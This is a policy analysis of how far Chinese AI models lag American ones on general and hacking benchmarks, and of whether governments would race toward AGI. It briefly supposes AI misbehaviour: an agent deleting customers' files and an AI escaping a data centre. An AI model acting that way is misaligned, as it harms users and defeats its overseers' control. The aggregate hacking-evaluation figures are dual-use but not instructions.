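For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago an American model first scored higher, then averages these lags. The lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a stronger model, and then it drops. Between 2023 and late 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The high came from GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American.

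These figures measure how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese model. The gap can also be measured forwards, by forecasting how long China will take to match today's best American model. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The forward-looking gap is longer when the leader has just made a big jump.

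### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable estimate for China too. But Epoch used a lenient rule that counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

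CAISI found a longer lag for V4 Pro. On nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and none of those American models was more than seven weeks old. But scaling01 points out that Moonshot's list included no hacking tests and no serious mathematics. K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's FrontierMath,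 a set of very hard mathematics problems. Using the results available then, scaling01 estimated K3's score on Epoch's index at 155.5, which would put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier.

On 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more training in the later stages. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, giving each a fixed weight. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3 scored 44 points on the index and K3.1 Pro scored 55, enough for fourth place.

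Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a harder version that mostly uses tests with hidden questions or answers. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although the models were the same.

In the newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. This figure uses Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* describes the index as another item response theory estimate. Raschka put Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, 177 days behind, so K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open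 model, was well ahead of this American one.

Stanford HAI's 2026 index says that the performance gap between the US and China has "effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. The leading models scored about 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Arena uses the same 400-point formula as CAISI, so a 40-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead in everyday conversation, but most people's questions on Arena are too easy to show which model could do a week of engineering. Bloomberg Intelligence also states the gap as a percentage, which likewise depends on the scale of the underlying test.

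### Measurements of hacking ability

Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability more thoroughly than most other skills because it is dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and CAISI's own tests matched the same two models.

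The British institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

A week after Moonshot announced K3, the two governments published a joint result, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It has no estimate in months, but the differences from the leading American models were large:

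| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wide error range because it is based only on the Chrome test. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

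Within three months, Moonshot's score on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index rose from 41% with K3 to 64% with K3.1 Pro. This supports the explanation that Moonshot had simply trained K3 less on hacking, though the index uses different tests from the governments'. On Epoch AI's hacking index, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

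### Why the answers differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro has undergone more kinds of testing than most Chinese models. The Intelligence Index figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* and uses the index's pre-October version.

| Test | Closest US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
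| British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| British simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| US government's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

**Public and hidden tests.** Developers can study a public benchmark and train on similar tasks, and the answers may leak into the training data by accident. CAISI's results for V4 Pro seem to fit this explanation:

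| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Hidden | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Hidden | 44% | 60% | 78% |

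V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics and science tests but well behind on both hidden tests and on the hacking test, which is public. The three tests where it trails are all hard, so much of the apparent effect of hiding the questions may come from the other public tests being too easy to separate good models. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* makes the related argument that each benchmark belongs to a particular era and no fixed set measures the gap well for long.

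The new Intelligence Index also mixes these effects. Scientific research tasks done on a computer make up 15% of its weight. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 25 points below Opus 5.5 on an early version of those tasks. If the difference is similar in the index, it accounts for nearly four points of the 12-point gap, whether or not the questions were hidden.

Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly work harder than closed ones to raise their scores on public benchmarks. The results of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro are somewhat consistent with this. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 13% to 67% in three months, while its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose only from 47% to 52%. Moonshot could fairly reply that it had trained the model to do longer practical work, which customers pay for, and that American companies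 also train for popular benchmarks. Testing the model on new tasks of the same kind would settle the question.

Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, which is fair for comparing ability but makes cheap models look less useful than they are. In the British network simulation, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 V4 Pro runs. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and if that is its true rate, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

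Chinese models did worse in the simulated attack than on short hacking tasks. A long task requires a model to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, and one failure can end the attempt. UK AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it had far fewer simulations than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of the plan. But long tasks matter more for AGI, since most valuable work takes people more than a few minutes.

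The organizations that report test results may have a stake in them. DeepSeek and Moonshot choose which of their results to publish. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and might like to show that they work. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, published its method, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. In September 2026 Mozilla, which has long promoted open-source software, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch's figure is the same, so Mozilla's support for open-source software probably did not affect its estimate much.

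### Models that the public cannot use

American companies sometimes have a model for months before the public gets it. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April for a limited group of users. The public got a model of similar ability on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anyone who dated this level of ability by public releases alone would therefore be about three and a half months late.

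If every American model had the same delay, a measured lag of five months would mean an actual lag of more than eight. But Chinese companies also hold their models for some time before release, so a fair comparison would count from the day each company finished training. Nobody outside the companies knows those dates. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag, which seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary release. For a model that a company considers dangerous, the difference could be several months.

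Mythos did not change K3's estimated lag, because K3 was well below Mythos's level. A secret American model affects the backward-looking lag only after a Chinese model reaches the same ability. Until then, the United States is stronger than the published figures suggest. K3 may also have looked so close in July because American companies were holding back their next models, as scaling01 suspects. A Chinese company could also keep its best model to itself, but a company that is behind usually gains more from publicity.

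### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag is much shorter than it was in early 2024, when China had nothing as good as the year-old GPT-4. The more recent trend depends on the measure:

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, open-weight models | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Intelligence Index, older version | Nearly 10 months (December 2024) | 2 to 3.5 months (by June 2026) |
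| British hacking tests | 6 to 10 months (January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| US government tests | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |

Three of the four measures fell, but the index that relied most on public tests fell the most. The US government's two figures are only two months apart and cover models from different companies, so they don't establish a trend. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) gives an earlier reason for doubt. On WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, open models still had not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months, though many people thought DeepSeek's R1 had caught up.

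Extending a trend line has already produced one bad forecast. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a steady lag of just under five months, which has held up much better. scaling01's projections in July also depended on the index used. Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never catch up on Epoch's index.

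Chinese models' lag behind the US frontier most likely shrank a lot in 2024 and has since fluctuated around roughly half a year. It is very unlikely to have closed, because American models lead on nearly every hard test that outsiders have run. It is unlikely to be more than a year in general ability, unless American companies have much stronger secret models than anyone suspects. A real change of one or two months a year would be hard to detect, because Epoch's choice of matching rule alone moves its estimate from four months to six.

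Evidence from the next year may be easier to interpret. If the new limits on rented chips and distillation delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot while American companies keep releasing theirs, the lag will grow by one month for each month of delay.

Even a steady lag can mean a large difference in what the models can do. scaling01 reports that the length of the software tasks the best models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long.

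## Whether a state would race toward AGI

A lag of about half a year could lead China to sprint toward AGI or to conclude that it would lose little by waiting, depending on what Beijing believes about the technology. Washington, in turn, must decide how much risk to accept to stay ahead. Neither government is currently in an all-out race to AGI. The United States is closer to one, but China's position could change quickly.

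### Four beliefs behind a race

A government would probably accept the extra cost and danger of a race only if it believed four things:

- AGI is near. If it is thirty years away, there is little reason to hurry now.
- The first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Otherwise it would be cheaper to let a rival pay for the research and then copy it.
- It has a real chance of winning.
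- A rival's AGI would be worse than an accident with its own, since hurrying leaves less time for safety work.

China's leaders don't clearly believe any of these. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI has since become a higher priority for Beijing. But it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. In its main policy texts, Beijing urges officials to seize the opportunities of AI but does not claim that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else. With about a tenth of the world's compute, China also looks unlikely to win. The last belief is the hardest to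 judge, because the Party's press has warned about both American AI and loss of control.

American companies hold these beliefs more firmly than their government does. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration's chip controls were reportedly meant in part to secure a lead in AGI, while the Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American technology dominant worldwide. Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he uses "AI" to mean AI of every kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which quotes the line, points out that a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to have approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

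Rendall and colleagues say the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended. The administration also opposes regulation, arguing that competitors would gain. Washington is therefore accepting some extra risk of an accident to stay ahead of China, although it is unclear whether its goal is AGI.

No state other than the United States and China has a realistic chance of winning alone. Those two have more than four-fifths of the world's compute, although a 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. A smaller country that expects AGI soon would do better to align with one of them. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in July 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan probably have more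 influence through the chipmaking machines and chips they supply than they would have by entering the race.

### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple mathematical model to study how careful competitors would be. In the version with two teams, one leads in capability by Δ, and both know it. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the higher score builds AGI.

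If the winner's level of precautions is s, the AGI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. A team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- building a safe AGI itself: 1
- the other team building a safe AGI: 1 − e
- disaster: 0

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

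The leader's choice follows in four steps:

1. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e).
2. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
3. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader also wants to avoid disaster, so it takes as many precautions as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

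This gives:

s = min(1, Δ/e), with a probability of disaster of 1 − s

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's precautions (s) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses precautions of 0.6, the follower can overtake with precautions just under 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4. Staying behind would give it only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options give the follower 0.2, so it gains nothing by lowering its precautions to overtake. If the lead is 0.5 instead, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

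The model divides the lead by the delay that full precautions would cause. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If full precautions would delay its AGI by a year, its lead is 0.5 and it can take all of them. If they would delay it by two and a half years, its lead is only 0.2. So we cannot judge how dangerous a race would be from the lag in months alone. We would also need to know how long it takes to make AGI safe, which nobody knows.

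The derivation includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's. How careful the United States could be as the leader would then depend on how much China minded coming second. An American policy that made second place look intolerable to Beijing would reduce the time Americans had for safety work, even if it did nothing to help China catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about everyone's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while one that is unsure of its position may not. More accurate measurements of the gap between countries might therefore make a race more dangerous instead of calming it.

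### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the competition ends when one team builds AGI, but another country might build its own a few months later. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and that this could be too expensive or fail. Coming first would then be worth less than the model assumes.

In the model, the lead is also fixed, and the only way to go faster is to drop precautions. Real countries can buy more chips, hire more researchers or copy each other. Some safety work even helps a developer compete, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that clear rules often speed up innovation because companies face less uncertainty. He relies partly on research about environmental regulation, so it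 is uncertain how far this applies to frontier AI.

Nobody knows the probability of disaster. If several developers estimate it honestly, the most optimistic one is likely to go ahead first, and its estimate may well be too low. A government that thought its precautions were adequate could therefore cause a disaster without deciding to take a big risk.

Instead of speeding up or accepting defeat, a follower could steal the leader's model, or sabotage or attack its data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless computing. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The follower might then risk war rather than accept permanent weakness, and a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would be more likely to escalate.

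Perhaps the most important thing the model leaves out is competition within countries. Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, are nearly level, so the leading American company's lead is close to zero. The model then predicts very few precautions, however far behind China is. Slowing China down would do little to change this. Rules that applied to all American developers could help more, by stopping any of them from gaining an advantage through carelessness.

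### Why a follower might hold back

Following the leader in AI is cheap as long as the leader's methods keep leaking out, as they did with reasoning models. A Chinese government that expects this to continue can let American investors pay for the research that fails. It would have to reconsider this strategy if American companies began to keep their best models and methods to themselves.

Adoption also pays sooner. An AI system that finds faults on a production line makes money this year, while a training run aimed at AGI may produce nothing. The Wire China describes Beijing's main goal for AI as moving the economy away from low-cost exports. China can do a lot of that with existing models.

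The Party may also fear losing control. Chinese officials want AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy, according to VandeHei. A race to AGI would give enormous power to a few companies, and perhaps to the AI itself. The Party has given up economic gains before to control a powerful company. In 2020 Beijing stopped the record stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, shortly after its founder Jack Ma had criticised regulators. But the same fear could also lead the Party to pursue AGI, which could make surveillance and censorship far more effective. The Party might also see a foreign AGI as a bigger threat than a Chinese one.

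China also has nuclear weapons, which may make second place tolerable. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from an opponent with superintelligence. Others fear that such an AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. If Chinese generals agree with Fearon, they would see an American AGI as a serious disadvantage but not a threat to China's survival.

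### Why it might speed up

A visible American lead could still shock Beijing into action. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States was less than four months from launching its own. The American public still reacted strongly, and within a year the US government had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had voted large sums for science education.

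China may already have had a milder shock of this kind. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, and the State Council issued its national AI plan two months later. Officials must have started drafting the plan well before the match, so the match cannot have caused it, though it probably helped the plan get attention.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a far greater achievement than winning at Go. Beijing has not yet announced a crash programme in response, but only a few weeks have passed, and a mathematical proof doesn't threaten anyone. An American AI that could disable Chinese air defences would be much closer to Sputnik, because Sputnik also showed that Soviet rockets could carry a warhead to the United States.

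Fear of a lock-out is the other main reason to speed up. Washington has restricted chips and rented computing power, and in June it briefly cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators agree that more restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. But using only Chinese chips slows down China's AI while making it safer from sanctions, and Beijing has so far accepted the delay. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the November summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while it built up its own chip industry.

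A permanent lock-out would be more dangerous. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States build a large lead, use some of it to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting that regime, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. Any Chinese official who read the proposal would have good reason to fear coming second.

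At present the reasons for holding back are probably stronger, because they match how Beijing is using its money and chips. But nearly all of them assume that China can tolerate being second. That assumption would be much harder to defend if American AI started to improve itself and China's lag grew from months to years. China would also have less chance of winning by then, so its leaders might turn to sabotage or diplomacy instead of racing.

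### Does talk of a race create one?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress has not created one. But the proposal gave Beijing an official American document that called for a race, at a time when there was little evidence that China was racing toward AGI.

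Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "the most dangerous fiction". In his chapter of that name, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and others may be exaggerating. In The Wire China, he and Loke point out that American AI companies invoke China when they ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race is between those companies.

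A false claim that China is racing toward AGI can become true if each side reacts to the other. Washington hears the claim, so it cuts regulation and tightens export controls. Beijing concludes that the US is trying to win and speeds up its own work, which seems to confirm the original claim.

Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Some forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. The US government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental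 missiles than the United States.

The comparison with the missile gap is imperfect. The Soviet Union was trying to build a large missile force, and it might have done so whatever the Americans said. Chinese AI companies have also built real models that outsiders can test. But satellites could count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for AI. A mistaken belief in a secret Chinese AGI project could therefore last longer than the belief in the missile gap did.

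This talk has already had one effect that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that such sacrifices gain a country very little, because rivals soon match any advance. A lead of around half a year supports his point better than the benchmark percentages he cites. His argument would fail if automated research turned a short lead into a permanent one.

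People who think the rivalry is real have good replies. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, describes a Chinese leadership that considers AI central to its competition with the United States and uses every means to get stronger, including large-scale distillation of American models. Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead because attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Neither claim requires China to be racing for AGI. For example, a free Chinese model that helps criminals break into hospitals is a problem even if it is a year behind American models.

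Daniel Remler, one of CNAS's experts on Chinese AI, also concludes in a report summarised there that talk of a race is unhelpful, even though he considers advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US security. Because of that threat, he wants policymakers to measure how dangerous the models are instead of asking who is ahead.

Aschenbrenner makes the best argument for racing, which is that a bigger lead leaves more time for safety. This holds in the precipice model as long as enmity stays the same. But in the table, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 gains nothing if enmity also doubles from 0.5 to 1. The plan also depends on the leader using its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US administration would.

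It is hard to show that American talk has changed Chinese policy. The half-sentence on AGI in Beijing's five-year plan came sixteen months after the commission's proposal, but by then R1 had appeared and American companies had sharply increased their spending, and any of these could explain it. The claim that talk has already produced a race is therefore weak, though it is reasonable to warn that it could.

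### What governments might actually do

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how Americans reacted in an exercise when told that China had started to race. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, ran the exercise six times. Participants joined a simulated meeting led by a national security adviser and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

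They received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and was asking for government support.

Participants' recommendations depended largely on their beliefs about being first to AGI. Those who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that would bypass normal government procedures and could destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who prioritized safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

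These results fit the four beliefs well, but the participants were given a Chinese race as a premise, so the exercise is not evidence of whether China would start one. Most of their practical ideas, such as more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for AI companies, would help American companies whether or not China was racing.

The first scenario shows why participants wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly. At about $27,000 per chip, China could buy more than seven million H200s with $200 billion, enough for over eight times the computing power that Huawei's chip production is expected to add in 2026. China could not get nearly that many chips within a year. An adviser who didn't know the supply figures might therefore see no reason to doubt the 12-month deadline and recommend an emergency response to a plan that could not work.

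CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The most dangerous decisions would come in the middle two, when the country behind might try to stop the leader. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI might arrive gradually or in secret. A government might then not notice that it had won or lost.

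Among other things, CNAS recommends that Washington:

- set up diplomatic channels on AI with China and make sure AGI is on the agenda
- track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models
- rehearse, in a simulated crisis, at what point and by what means it would block a Chinese AGI project
- get ready to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first.

The last of these is effectively a plan to follow. If it would make sense for the United States to steal or copy AGI, it would make sense for China too, which weakens the case for either country to take great risks to be first. The exercise on stopping China could instead encourage a race. Planning for such a crisis is prudent, but Chinese officials who learned of the exercise might conclude that they should build AGI before anyone could intervene.

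Experts disagree about whether speed itself is the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) ask which would be riskier, the uncertain years before AGI or the hurried competition to build it. If the uncertain years are riskier, a government has some reason to get through them quickly, but it would then look exactly like one racing to win.

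### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Those talks would be the governments' first on AI under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted.

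When Xi visited Washington in September, both sides put the result in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "Super Intelligence". They commit the two governments to:

- a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting in November (the American text says "by November")
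- a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Neither text limits what anyone may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI escaping from a Chinese data centre might qualify, but Beijing would first have to admit that it had happened.

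The results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November were vaguer. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports, but he did not explain what they would be. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

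China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Its one sentence on AI reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The military agreement may still be real, since leaders sometimes agree on things before officials draft a text, but the United States cannot easily hold China to an agreement that China's own account leaves out.

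Competition continued that same week. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department announced its new limits on chips and rented computing power. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

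Rivals can cooperate on avoiding accidents while competing hard. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles for years afterward. A similar channel for AI could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war without slowing anyone's research.

An agreement to slow research would have to let each side check that the other was complying. The largest training runs still need big sites that use a lot of power and are visible to satellites, so some monitoring is possible. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make monitoring much harder. They suggest starting with joint safety research, which they consider more achievable and which they say would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control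 it. The two countries could begin this without much trust, though each would worry about revealing how its best models work.
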